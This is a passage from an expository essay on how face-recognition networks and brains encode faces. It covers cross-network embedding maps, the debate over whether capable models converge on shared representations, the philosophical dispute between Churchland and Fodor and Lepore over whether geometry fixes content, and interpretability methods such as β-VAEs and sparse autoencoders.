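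The maps can also identify people whose embeddings were supposed to be anonymous. Someone who obtains a few hundred matching pairs of embeddings from two systems can map an embedding from one into the other and look up the name there. McNeely-White and colleagues did something close to this in a US defence research programme, linking faces they had never seen across two systems they had no access to.

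### Why accuracy after a map can mislead

The 2020 study also includes a warning about image classifiers, which have a final layer of weights C that turns features into class scores. Suppose the first network calculates C_A f_A(x) and the second C_B f_B(x). If the second network has at least as many features as classes and no row of C_B is a mixture of the others, there is a table C_B⁺ for which C_B C_B⁺ = I. Choosing the map M = C_B⁺ C_A then gives

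C_B M f_A(x) = C_B C_B⁺ C_A f_A(x) = C_A f_A(x)

When given the mapped features, the second network's classifier makes exactly the same predictions as the first network. The calculation does not use the features f_B, so the accuracy would be just as high if they were random numbers.

McNeely-White and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their maps to the features without using the classifiers. As a check, they included a classifier with random weights. Mapping its features into trained networks gave at most 5.5 per cent accuracy on 1,000 classes. This was far below the trained networks' results but well above guessing, so even an untrained network's features keep some information about a picture. The face test is even less vulnerable to the problem because it has no final classifier. A mapped embedding counts as correct only if it lands near the embeddings that the second network produces.

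### Comparisons with the human brain

Neuroscientists now use a method much like Laakso and Cottrell's, called representational similarity analysis. They record the brain's response to each picture, calculate how different every pair of responses is, and correlate these differences with those from another brain or a network. As *Statistical inference on representational geometries* explains, the comparison leaves out what each neuron does, so researchers don't have to match individual neurons across brains.

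The pattern of distances can identify what people were looking at. Townsend describes an experiment in which Raizada and Connolly took brain scans of six people viewing eight categories of stimuli. For each person, they removed the category labels, tried all 40,320 ways of putting them back, and chose the one whose similarities best matched the average of the other five people. Across all six people, they got 44 of the 48 labels right.

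With faces, brains and networks match only partially. In 2019 Shany Grossman and colleagues used recordings from electrodes in the brains of 33 patients. At face-selective sites, the distances between responses to different faces matched the distances between the responses of a network that recognises faces about as well as people do. But only the network's intermediate layers showed this match, and it disappeared when the network was given altered pictures that preserved the person's identity. Grossman and colleagues concluded that these brain areas are more involved in perceiving how a face looks in a particular picture than in recognising whose face it is.

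In 2023 Guo Jiahui and colleagues replaced still photographs with more than 700 short videos of unfamiliar people. They compared networks of several designs, brain scans, and the way people arranged the faces by similarity. The distances between faces were similar across networks, across brains, and across people's arrangements. The networks' later intermediate layers again best matched the brain scans and the human arrangements. The final layers, which training shapes most directly to separate individuals, matched both much less well. People had arranged the faces mostly by broad attributes, so the result may partly reflect a task that did not require telling individuals apart.

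Both studies are consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that networks trained on identity predict macaque face cells poorly. The embedding, which recognition systems use and which carries over well from one network to another, is apparently not the layer that most resembles the brain's face areas.

### The claim that all capable models converge

Some researchers think the similarity between face networks is one case of a much more general pattern. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, their spaces become more alike, even if the networks are trained on different kinds of data, because they all model the same world. They gave three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so networks with broader abilities have fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best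 representation. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the options further.

Huh and colleagues measured how similar two networks were by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in both and counting what share appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. The researchers then compared vision models with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia, checking whether pictures that were neighbours in a vision model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models.

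The most striking result in favour of shared geometry comes from text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, translated embeddings from one text model into another's space without a single matching pair. They collected embeddings of a million passages from one model and of a million different passages from the other, and trained a translator to meet several conditions:

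- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
- Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return it to where it started.
- Translation should preserve the relations between embeddings.

This can work only if the cloud of embeddings has a distinctive shape, because a perfectly round cloud would fit equally well after any rotation.

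Jha and colleagues tested 20 translations among five models. In batches of 8,192 texts, the correct embedding was the closest to the translated one 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Six of the 20 translations are poor evidence, because they were among three models that shared an ancestor, and the right text was nearly always closest even without translation. For the other 14, the right text was almost never closest without translation. The method was much less reliable on patient records, which differ from the encyclopaedia text used in training. The right record was closest 60 per cent of the time with one translation and only 1 per cent with another. Training was also unstable, so they kept the best of several runs.

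### Critics of convergence

Most of the 2026 criticism concerns the comparison between pictures and text, where the claim is boldest. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they learned. One common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between items in one network with those in the other. Even for unrelated data, its score rises as the number of units grows relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, while two with 40 layers each have 1,600.

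To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture and repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. They then counted only the similarity above what shuffled data would usually reach. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

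Even the shared neighbours may be weaker evidence than they seem. The original tests used only 1,024 captioned pictures, so an item's nearest neighbours were often not very similar to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million, and the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 13.5 to 0.8 per cent. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data did not show this drop. In a collection with many pictures of cars, a vision model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable, which suggests that the two kinds of model share broad categories but not fine detail.

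*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts that distances match poorly between networks but argues that the agreement on which items are related extends beyond near neighbours. The paper links all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of connections (a minimum spanning tree) and counts the connections that two networks share. The overlap rises with the models' ability, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. When the shared connections must also have similar lengths, the scores fall and the trend flattens.

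Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think these studies disagree largely because they measure different things. About 88 per cent of the shared connections in the trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. They also attribute part of the drop in large collections to the measure itself, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among millions of items than among 1,024. However, they found that correcting the best match over all layers can erase a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, larger language models still had higher corrected CKA scores. They think it is still unresolved whether whole geometries converge.

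A high CKA score between trained models is not enough to show that they learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.612 between trained language models and 0.864 between models with random weights. The untrained models had learned nothing, so their similarity must have come from their shared design and the inputs.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes more broadly that proponents of the convergence hypothesis may be mistaking spurious correlation for representation. That is a fair worry about uncorrected scores, but spurious correlation does not explain why shared neighbours remained after the correction, or how Jha and colleagues could match thousands of texts without paired examples.

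Convergence is much easier for two face networks than for an image network and a text network, because face networks receive the same kind of input and their training rewards the same thing. But the tests with larger collections are still relevant to face networks, because recognition in a large gallery depends on very small distances. An equivalent test would give two face networks the same gallery of millions and count how many of the ten most similar strangers they have in common for each probe. Linear maps that work at one false match in 100 cannot show whether the networks would agree on those strangers.

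### Equal distances from different features

Two networks can produce identical distances between faces while responding to different features. Suppose one network has a single unit that measures nose width, and another has a single unit that measures how dark the hair is. If each of four people happens to have the same value on both units, the distances between those people will be the same in both networks.

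| Person | Nose width | Hair darkness | Hair darkness after A and D swap wigs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The six distances are the same in both networks, so the correlation is 1, and a map between the two spaces would be perfect. If the four people are wearing wigs and A and D swap theirs, the distances change in the hair network but not in the nose network, and the correlation falls to 0.03.

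The overlap is never this neat in real collections, but hair, age, sex and face shape go together often enough to raise a similarity score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism from such scores could explain why studies comparing deep networks with primate vision have reached contradictory conclusions. The comparison has to include pictures in which these features vary independently, such as the same person with different hair, or different people with the same hair. Adding more photographs like the existing ones does not help, because the same features go together in those too.

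## Does the geometry settle what the points represent?

A network that responds to noses and one that responds to hair can place the same four people at the same distances from one another. Philosophers would ask whether the points in the two networks have the same content, meaning whether they represent the same thing. Paul Churchland came to think that the arrangement of the points settles their content. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore, philosophers at Rutgers University, argued against him through most of the 1990s.

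### Content from named axes

Churchland initially accepted the labels on the axes as correct. On this view, a concept is a region of the labelled space, and two concepts are similar if their regions are close together.

Churchland wanted to replace sameness of meaning, which had become hard to defend, with similarity of meaning. W. V. Quine had persuaded him and many others that no principled line separates the beliefs that belong to a word's meaning from the rest, and two people rarely share all their beliefs about a thing.

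Fodor and Lepore replied that the geometry only restates the old problems. Closeness depends on the axes, so they asked three things about them:

- **What constrains the choice of axes?** One could sort faces by their noses, or noses by the faces they belong to. One could place the typical apple in a space of colours, or typical red in a space of fruits. A theorist who may add axes freely could even give every concept its own axis, and would then have explained nothing about how concepts are related.
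- **What makes an axis stand for one property and not another?** Concepts get their content from their positions on the axes, so the axes cannot get theirs from the concepts without a circle. Perhaps the redness axis stands for red because red things activate it. But then dogs could fix the content of "dog" in the same way, and the space would be unnecessary.
- **How can people with different axes share a concept?** Suppose one person's concept of Nebraska includes its distance from Guadalajara, and another person has never heard of Guadalajara. Their spaces have different axes, and the theory does not define similarity between them.

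They suspected that Churchland did not worry about the choice of axes because he tacitly allowed only sensory properties. The problem is worse than they described for a trained face network, because a rotation can replace all the axes without changing any face's neighbours.

### Position among the prototypes

In 1998 Churchland stopped relying on the axes. On his new view, quoted in Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), a point's content depends on its position relative to the other points that have content, and on its causal relations to lasting features of the environment. Churchland took the idea from Laakso and Cottrell, who had compared networks with different numbers of units using only the distances between points in each network.

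Churchland, in *Neurophilosophy at Work*, illustrates the idea with two imaginary networks that sort photographs of faces into four "hillbilly" families, including the Hatfields and the McCoys. Each hidden layer has one prototype per family. Lines between the four prototypes form a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners and six edges. The networks may differ in every weight and in their number of units, and nobody needs to know what any unit responds to. To compare them, Churchland applies the measure that Townsend later tested to the lengths of the edges:

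SIM = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Here AB and A′B′ are the lengths of matching edges in the two networks. If five edges match exactly and the sixth is 8 in one network and 12 in the other, the sixth contributes 4/20 = 0.2, and SIM is 1 − 0.2/6, or about 0.97.

### Axes that are neurons and axes that are properties

Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that Churchland had solved a different problem from the one they had raised. They had asked how minds whose semantic axes stand for different properties can share a concept, whereas Laakso and Cottrell had shown how to compare networks with different numbers of neurons. Even a perfect method for matching brain states would not show that matching states have the same content. Showing that requires a separate argument, which they did not find in Churchland's work.

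They supported this with an example about rocks. One person has only three semantic axes: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. Another person has the same three, plus an axis for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are livelier than turtles. Their concepts of a rock seem quite different, even though they put rocks in the same place on the three axes they share.

The example is a problem for anyone who compares only the shared axes. It is less of a problem for Churchland's measure, SIM, which uses distances across all of each person's axes. Suppose rocks and bricks differ by 0.1 on the shared axes, and the second person also gives rocks 0.9 for animacy and bricks 0. The distance between rocks and bricks is then 0.1 for the first person and about 0.91 for the second, and SIM would reflect that difference.

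Fodor and Lepore's example about neurons is harder to answer. Suppose a pattern of activity in a group of neurons has the function of making an animal flee. In a larger brain, the same pattern in the same neurons, with the same connections to one another, might do something else or nothing. The distances among the group's patterns could stay the same while their function changed.

They also doubted that similarity could replace sameness, however well one measured it. Explanations of what people do depend on exactly what they want and believe. Someone may care a great deal which of two very similar twins they marry. The twins' points nearly coincide in a face-space, so a difference that matters enormously to that person appears as a very small distance. Shea replies that a theory of similarity can keep sameness as its limiting case, even if two systems rarely reach it. This answers the charge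 of incoherence, but the twins' points would still be close together.

Churchland denied that he had confused the two kinds of axis. He wrote that the box with an axis for nose width was meant to introduce the idea to beginners, and that about twenty pages later in the same book he contrasts it with the whole-face patterns that excite the units of Cottrell's network. On this view, a coordinate measures how closely a photograph resembles one such pattern. People have no everyday word for the pattern, and the coordinate has little significance apart from the other coordinates.

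Churchland also argued that SIM compares an abstract organisation rather than brain states, since two systems could score 1 while differing in every connection, and neither has to be a brain. He thought this organisation was a good candidate for content because it contains knowledge about the world. As evidence, he described a photograph of a woman called Mary with a grey bar over a fifth of her face. Cottrell's network still identified her, and the picture decoded from its hidden layer included eyes much like hers. Churchland argued that recognition always needs such knowledge. No law of nature connects socks as such to a child's senses, so a child can recognise socks only by learning how they differ from slippers, mittens and much else.

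This is a good argument that detecting a thing takes knowledge, though it doesn't show that the knowledge is part of the content. A chemist needs a lot of theory to build an arsenic detector, but the detector's reading is about arsenic, not the theory.

### Matching the families without their names

In *Semantics San Diego Style* (1999), Evan Tiffany found a different gap in the 1998 account. SIM compares matching edges, so someone must first decide which prototypes match. Churchland had paired the prototypes that photographs of the same family produce. If the comparison depends on external causes, the geometry alone has not fixed the content. Churchland called the complaint understandable and accepted that SIM requires an initial pairing.

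His 2007 answer was to remove the family names and find the pairing from the two shapes. The procedure for two tetrahedra is as follows:

1. Lay the longest edge of one solid along the longest edge of the other.
2. Of the two ways round, choose the one that brings the remaining corners level with each other along the edge.
3. Rotate one solid about the shared edge until the corners meet.
4. Try the mirror image of one solid as well, since a mirror image has the same distances.
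5. If nothing fits perfectly, try other edges and keep the pairing that leaves the smallest total gap between corners.

Corners that coincide have the same meaning, and corners that nearly coincide have similar meanings. The procedure does not take causes into account. By adopting it, Churchland dropped the causal half of his 1998 view and made sameness of meaning depend on internal structure alone.

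Matching by shape works in some real cases, such as Raizada and Connolly's brain scans and Jha and colleagues' text embeddings. But it needs a distinctive shape, and these cases show only that it can recover a pairing people had already fixed by other means.

### Symmetrical families

If the shape has symmetries, several pairings fit perfectly. For four families, the number of perfect pairings depends on the six distances:

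| Distances between prototypes | Perfect pairings |
|---|---|
| All six different | 1 |
| One pair of families closer together, the other five distances equal | 4 |
| All six equal | 24 |

In the middle row, swapping the two close families, the two others, or both pairs leaves every distance unchanged. One could then translate a Hatfield prototype equally well as "Hatfield" or "McCoy".

Churchland accepts this result and compares it to a drawing of a bearded face that looks the same upside down because the hair and beard swap places. But he thinks it hardly matters, because a network with many connections is extremely unlikely to produce an exact symmetry.

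But training can push a network towards one. A loss such as ArcFace's rewards wide angles between categories, and the widest arrangement of four directions is the one in which all of them are equally far apart. Real likenesses between the families would then survive only as small departures from symmetry, and chance differences between two training runs could outweigh them. Suppose two networks have these distances:

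| Pair of families | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Hatfields and McCoys | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Hatfields and third family | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| McCoys and third family | 10.4 | 10.1 |
| Hatfields and fourth family | 11.0 | 11.3 |
| McCoys and fourth family | 11.4 | 11.1 |
| Third and fourth families | 9.0 | 9.0 |

SIM is 0.991 when the families are correctly paired and 0.997 when the Hatfields and McCoys are exchanged. Churchland's procedure would exchange them at the first step, because the longest edge joins the McCoys to the fourth family in one network and the Hatfields to the fourth family in the other. It would translate "Hatfield" as "McCoy" even if both networks sorted every photograph correctly.

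More prototypes usually give a more distinctive shape, but only if separate networks arrive at roughly the same one. Townsend's small face networks arrived at different shapes, so by Churchland's criterion they share few concepts, although they recognise the same people.

### Two subjects with the same shape

Suppose that another network sorts recordings of birdsong into four species, and that its prototypes form the same irregular tetrahedron as the family prototypes. Only one pairing of the two sets of prototypes fits, and SIM is 1. If shape alone determines meaning, the Hatfield prototype means the same as, say, the robin prototype.

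Churchland could reply that a person's concepts form a far larger structure, and that two unrelated subjects would almost never match throughout. But the rarity of such a match doesn't explain what makes the robin prototype represent robins.

Churchland could also accept the result. He compares his kind of meaning to an architect's drawing. Two printouts portray the same house whether or not anyone builds it, and one can tell that they match without looking at a house. But if a builder puts up two houses from the same plans, the drawing fits both equally well. Comparing shapes can show that two drawings agree, but it doesn't settle which house either drawing is about.

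Churchland's main argument against relying on causes uses the example of a car's satellite navigation. The same signal can move the marker on a street map, a helicopter pilot's map of hills and towers, or a city's map of its sewers. These maps show different things, so the signal cannot determine what they show.

That is a strong objection to any theory based only on the immediate cause. But a causal theorist can appeal to a different cause, since the makers of the sewer map surveyed sewers and those of the street map surveyed streets.

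Churchland says instead that a map represents a subject if some mapping carries the relations in the subject over to the map. He expects the brain to use many kinds of mapping, whichever are useful. That freedom makes suitable mappings easy to find. The same four prototypes could map onto four families, four birds or four towns, as long as the distances between them matched. The map's shape rules out subjects with the wrong structure but leaves many others possible.

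### Clusters and what causes them

Shea uses the geometry to find what has content, and uses the causes of those things to determine what the content is. In this account, a cluster of points in the hidden layer represents a property that is shared by the inputs that activate the cluster, distinguishes them from the inputs that activate other clusters, and is causally or constitutively relevant to what the output units represent.

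Shea attributes content to clusters because they help to explain the network's success on new inputs. A new photograph of a Hatfield differs in its pixels from every training photograph. If it lands in the Hatfield cluster because it shares the family's looks, and the network therefore names the family correctly, the shared looks explain the success. The cluster can also misrepresent, as when a photograph of someone outside the family lands there. Shea's examples include NETtalk, a network that converted written letters into speech sounds. Its hidden layer grouped vowels separately from consonants, although its designers had trained it only to produce individual sounds.

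This account easily handles the symmetrical families, since Hatfield photographs activate one cluster and McCoy photographs another. It also handles birdsong. Fodor and Lepore, who worried about different numbers of axes, assumed that each extra unit adds a semantic axis. Shea replies that networks with 80 and 200 units can sort the same photographs into the same clusters, even if the distances between clusters differ. A very high score on Laakso and Cottrell's measure is therefore good evidence that two networks trained on the same task have the same content, but they can have the same content without such a score.

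Because Shea's rule counts only relevant properties, it suits networks that have learned the right thing better than those that have learned something else, which are often the ones people most need to interpret. Shea describes an unpublished case in which researchers trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The original photographs with tanks were all taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, so the network learned to respond to the light and failed on a new batch. Shea's rule does not allow the natural description, that the hidden layer represented the light, because the light has no bearing on whether a tank is present.

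Shea's account is also harder to apply to current face-recognition systems. Shea identifies clusters from the training inputs that the network classifies correctly, and takes their content to depend partly on the outputs the designer specified. Photographs of a person who enrols after training form a new cluster that corresponds to no training photograph and no output unit. To apply the account to that cluster, one would have to treat the matching program's decisions as the outputs.

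Shea holds that a single coordinate normally has no content of its own, and he blames much of the confusion in this debate on reading content into separate units. The exception is a unit that marks out a cluster by itself, as each output unit does. Oddly, a hidden unit whose activation rose smoothly with nose width would not qualify, because smoothly varying noses don't form separate clusters. To cover such a unit, the account would have to be extended to continuous directions, much as Shea does with principal components for networks whose activity changes over time.

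### Resemblance that the system uses

Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie, philosophers at the University of Adelaide, keep the idea that a representation resembles its subject in structure, but they also require the resemblance to affect how the system works. Townsend, whose thesis they supervised, explains that relations among the network's states should correspond to relations in the subject, and that the network's processing should be sensitive to the relations among its states.

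A face-matching program fits this description well. Distances between embeddings correspond to differences between people, and the program accepts or rejects a match because of those distances. If a probe can find the lighting in an embedding but the program doesn't use it, the system doesn't represent the lighting. The requirement also helps with the birds, since the face program's decisions concern people. But applying it depends on knowing how the system uses the space, which can't be determined from the shape alone.

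On this account, a coordinate would represent nose width if it ordered faces from narrowest nose to widest and later processing used that order. Distance-based matching doesn't use the order along any single coordinate separately, so a rectified hidden unit is a better candidate than a coordinate of the embedding.

The evidence for structural resemblance is stronger for colour than for faces. In Townsend's colour networks, the relations between hidden states matched the relations in people's colour judgements, which Townsend regards as support for the approach. The face networks showed no such clear match, so a network's success is not enough to show that it has copied the structure its users have in mind.

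Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, develop the idea by letting a system use several resemblances at once. They start with a correspondence between embeddings sorted into clusters and photographs sorted by the person they show. It matches each cluster with a person and each photograph with its embedding. The correspondence is perfect if an embedding lies in a cluster exactly when its photograph shows the matching person.

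Mamak and Miłkowski also allow partial correspondence, in which the rule holds for only some photographs and clusters. Partial correspondence is very easy to achieve, because the rule also holds whenever the embedding lies outside a cluster and the photograph shows someone else. With 1,000 people, the rule would hold in about 99.8 per cent of cases even if the network assigned photographs to clusters at random. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how one measures the degree of correspondence, and they allow several methods.

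They do require more than correspondence. A mechanism that represents something must refer to a target, identify the target's characteristics and evaluate information about it, for instance by checking whether several sources agree. A typewriter responds to keystrokes but cannot evaluate the information they carry. A program that only compares one distance with a threshold seems not to meet that standard. A border gate that detected a conflict between a traveller's face and fingerprints would come closer.

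The framework is partly a reply to critics such as Facchin and Kohár, who oppose explaining cognition through representations. Mamak and Miłkowski answer that content makes a difference through comparisons among many correspondences rather than through a single resemblance. They also concede that matching patterns of distance cannot fully describe such a mechanism.

On their view, several classifications can apply to the same activations. One system might sort the same embeddings by person, sex and head angle, and use each classification for a different purpose. A coordinate could contribute to all of them, so it would be a mistake to look for its one true meaning. A researcher would have to say which classification the system was using.

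### Causes, history and function

A causal theorist would start with what activates a unit. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Fred Dretske's influential 1981 theory. Dretske based content on the information a state carries, and used the idea of function to separate the causes that determine content from incidental ones.

The distinction is necessary because nearly every unit responds to more than one thing. Suppose a unit responds to wide noses, and also to narrow noses whose shadows make them look wide. If everything that activates the unit counts as part of what it represents, then it represents "wide nose or misleading shadow", and it could never misrepresent a face.

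Fodor's own solution is to compare how the causes depend on one another. As Shea explains it, the unit means "wide nose" if shadows activate it only because wide noses do, while wide noses would activate it even if shadows did not. Shea objects that this describes the pattern without explaining it. In a trained network, the pattern would hold because of how the designer trained the network, so the training would explain what the unit means.

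One can therefore appeal to training and say that a coordinate represents nose width if training shaped it to respond to nose width because doing so reduced the error. This account is the most favourable to labelled coordinates. It also explains how a coordinate can misrepresent a face, since a unit trained to respond to nose width can still fail to do so. However, it makes what a coordinate represents depend on how the network came to have its weights. If a random number generator happened to produce the same weights as a trained network, the two networks would produce the same output for every photograph, but on this account only the trained one would represent faces.

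This account usually gives little basis for saying what a single coordinate of a face embedding represents, because training rewards the arrangement of the points and not any particular axes. At most, training gives the embedding as a whole the function of separating people. But if the designer trained one coordinate to equal measured nose width, that coordinate would have the function of representing nose width, regardless of the other coordinates. If a shadow then distorted its value, the coordinate would misrepresent the nose.

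## Can labels, sparsity or interventions single out meaningful axes?

Designers rarely train a single coordinate of a face network to match a measured feature such as nose width, so naming a coordinate requires other evidence that singles out particular axes. Researchers have looked for this evidence in people's judgements, in statistical constraints such as sparsity, and in experiments that change a photograph or an embedding.

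### Axes learned from people's choices

Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *A View From Somewhere*, derived dimensions for faces from people's similarity choices, without naming the dimensions in advance. They showed participants three faces at a time and asked them to pick the person who looked least like the other two, ignoring pose, expression, lighting and accessories. The 1,645 participants made 638,180 choices among 4,921 faces.

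The researchers then trained a network to predict the choices. The network gives each face a list of non-negative coordinates, and the similarity of two faces is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The chance that someone picks a face as the odd one out is proportional to e^s, where s is the similarity of the other two. Suppose the faces are K = (2, 0), L = (1, 0) and M = (0.5, 1). The similarities are 2 for K and L, 1 for K and M, and 0.5 for L and M, so people should pick M about 63 per cent of the time, L 23 per cent and K 14 per cent.

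Rotating the space would leave all these similarities unchanged, so people's choices alone cannot fix the axes. Training fixes them by adding a sparsity penalty on the sum of the coordinates and a second penalty that discourages negative values, such as the −0.35 that M's first coordinate would become after a 45-degree turn. The axes therefore come from both people's choices and the assumption that each face has a few positive properties.

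Training began with 128 dimensions and left 22 in use. Five runs from different starting points kept 27.4 on average, and the 22 had approximate counterparts in the other runs. Eight of the 22 had a correlation above 0.9 with another dimension, so at most 18 were clearly distinct. The 22 dimensions predicted 62 per cent of new choices among the same faces, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing and 65.5 per cent for always giving the majority's answer. A network that the team trained with ArcFace's loss to recognise people predicted 51.6 per cent.

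To name the dimensions, Andrews and colleagues had 84 people look at the faces sorted along one dimension at a time and describe what was changing. They grouped the 738 descriptions into 35 topics, such as "gender expression" and "face shape". The most common topics for a dimension corresponded well to the labels that attribute classifiers gave the same faces. The team's own names for the dimensions include "male", "elderly", "wide face", "balding" and "facial hair".

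People can agree on a topic more easily than on a name, since a topic like "face shape" covers both wide faces and long ones. But they could follow the orderings without names. When other people placed 20 new faces along each dimension by eye, the similarities calculated from their placements had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the network's own similarities.

The study's set-up shaped some of the dimensions. "Male" and "female" came out as separate dimensions, probably because the model did not allow negative coordinates. With negative values, it could have used a single axis running from one to the other. Andrews and colleagues also sampled the faces from 56 combinations of ethnicity, age and gender, which makes those differences hard to overlook when comparing three faces.

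Differences between people could provide better evidence about axes. If one person gives age twice as much weight as another does, the first person's judgements stretch the space along the age axis, and no rotated set of axes can describe that stretch by rescaling just one coordinate. The team fitted a weight for each person on each dimension, and accuracy on new faces fell from 61.7 to 52.8 per cent when they swapped the weights between people. But they fitted these weights after fixing the axes, so the result does not show that other axes would have done worse.

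### Features that change who a face seems to be

People's similarity choices show what they notice, which may not be what they need to recognise someone. Galit Yovel's group at Tel Aviv University studied recognition by altering faces. In *Face recognition depends on specialized mechanisms tuned to view-invariant facial features*, by Abudarham, Grosbard and Yovel, participants compared pairs of faces on 20 features, for example by saying which face had the thicker lips. They were good at detecting differences in hair, lip thickness, eye colour, eye shape and eyebrow thickness, even when the head turned. The group calls these features critical because replacing four or five of them made celebrities unrecognisable. Replacing non-critical features, such as eye distance, mouth size or nose shape, left the person recognisable, so Churchland's nose-width axis would be a doubtful guess about what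 people rely on.

The group then tested two networks with the same design, one trained to recognise 1,000 people and the other to classify objects. For each of 25 faces, they measured the distance between a photograph of the person and another photograph in which they had changed either critical or non-critical features. In the face network, changing critical features produced a larger distance than changing non-critical ones. This gap was smaller in the object network and absent in the raw pixels, so the critical changes were not simply bigger changes to the picture.

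Rosemblaum, Guy and colleagues (2025), in *Concurrent emergence of view invariance, sensitivity to critical features*, trained networks on 64 combinations of number of people (2 to 1,000) and photographs per person (1 to 300). Accuracy stayed at or below 75 per cent with fewer than ten people or fewer than five photographs per person. Sensitivity to the critical features grew with accuracy and with tolerance for turned heads. They infer that all three depend on similar features, though any two abilities that improve with training would also grow together.

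These experiments give good evidence that the embedding depends more on eyebrows and lips than on noses. They do not single out any set of axes, because they measure distances, which do not change when the axes are rotated.

### The β-VAE and single neurons

A β-VAE (beta variational autoencoder) is a compression network whose training makes some axes cheaper than others. For each photograph, the first half of the network gives every hidden unit an average μ and a spread σ. The unit's activation is a random draw from a bell curve with that average and spread, and the second half of the network redraws the face from these noisy activations. Training reduces

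reconstruction error + β × Σ ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

where the sum runs over the hidden units. A unit adds nothing to the sum if μ is 0 and σ is 1 for every photograph, but then it carries no information about the face. Carrying information has a cost, which rises with precision, and a larger β makes it more expensive.

This penalty can break the rotational symmetry because each unit has its own independent noise. Suppose that, to redraw faces well, the network must encode the width of the face with a noise variance of at most 0.01 and the smile with at most 0.25. If each unit's activations have a total variance of 1, its average penalty is −½ ln σ², where σ² is its noise variance. If each property has its own unit, the total penalty is 2.30 + 0.69 ≈ 3.00. If the units' axes lie at 45 degrees to the properties, noise from both units affects the width equally, so both need a variance of 0.01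 and the total rises to 4.61.

The advantage disappears if the two properties need the same precision, because every rotation is then equally efficient. Even when one set of axes is most efficient, which set that is depends on what matters for reconstructing pixels, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues rules out any general guarantee that those axes are the natural ones.

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Irina Higgins and colleagues looked for evidence in the brain that β-VAE units are meaningful axes. They compared the units with 159 neurons from the macaque face patch AM, recorded while monkeys viewed 2,100 faces. They predicted each neuron's firing from the units, using regression that sets most weights to zero. Their alignment score is high if a single unit receives nearly all the weight.

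The β-VAEs scored higher than every other model tested, including PCA, a face-recognition network and the active appearance model. They scored about as well as equally small groups of the neurons. Among 400 β-VAEs, those that separated the factors better also matched the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.96.

Higgins and colleagues then replaced the real neurons with mixtures of them, and the scores fell sharply. This comes close to testing whether the neurons' own axes are special, but each mixture was a weighted average of all 159 neurons with only positive weights. Even if the original neurons were uncorrelated, two such averages would typically have a correlation of about 0.64, so the mixtures were much more alike than rotated neurons would be. A random rotation would have been a fairer comparison.

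The names of the units are less certain than the match. When 300 people chose a label for each of 11 units from 17 options, on average 32.1 per cent agreed on one label, compared with 11.8 per cent expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9 to 70.5 per cent across units. The photographs excluded beards, headgear and strong expressions, so the study could not test whether a neuron labelled "gender" responds to beards.

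The units also capture only part of what the neurons encode. For about 10 per cent of the neurons, a single unit explained more than half as much of the firing as all 50 dimensions of the active appearance model did. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles* compares a similar model with the human brain and reports that the model's dimensions did not seem to capture fine details such as the position and size of the eyes or nose.

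### Sparse autoencoders

A β-VAE has to learn its own face-space, but a sparse autoencoder can analyse the embedding of an existing recognition network. It is a second network that copies the embedding through a much wider hidden layer, in which only a few units may be active at once. It approximates an embedding x as

x ≈ z1·d1 + z2·d2 + z3·d3 + …

where each d is a direction in the embedding space and each z is the activation of one hidden unit, usually called a feature. Nearly all the z's are zero for any given face. If someone rotated all the embeddings, rotating the directions in the same way would give an equally good solution. The method therefore looks for meaningful directions and gives the embedding's own coordinates no special role.

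In *FaceMINT*, Rot, Jutreša and colleagues (2025) trained several sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of two face-recognition networks, AdaFace and SwinFace. Many of the features were hard to interpret. Features active on more than a tenth of the photographs mostly showed no pattern, and very rare ones often responded to a single person. The researchers focused on features between these extremes, which were active on about 1,000 photographs, and named 16 of them.

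They showed 89 people the photographs that most activated 11 of these features and asked what the photographs had in common. The share of people who gave roughly the researchers' own answer varied enormously:

| Feature | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Caricatures, comics | 98.9% |
| Older men, beards | 97.7% |
| Bindi (a mark on the forehead) | 88.8% |
| Overweight | 59.6% |
| Squinting | 24.7% |
| Red cheeks | 19.1% |
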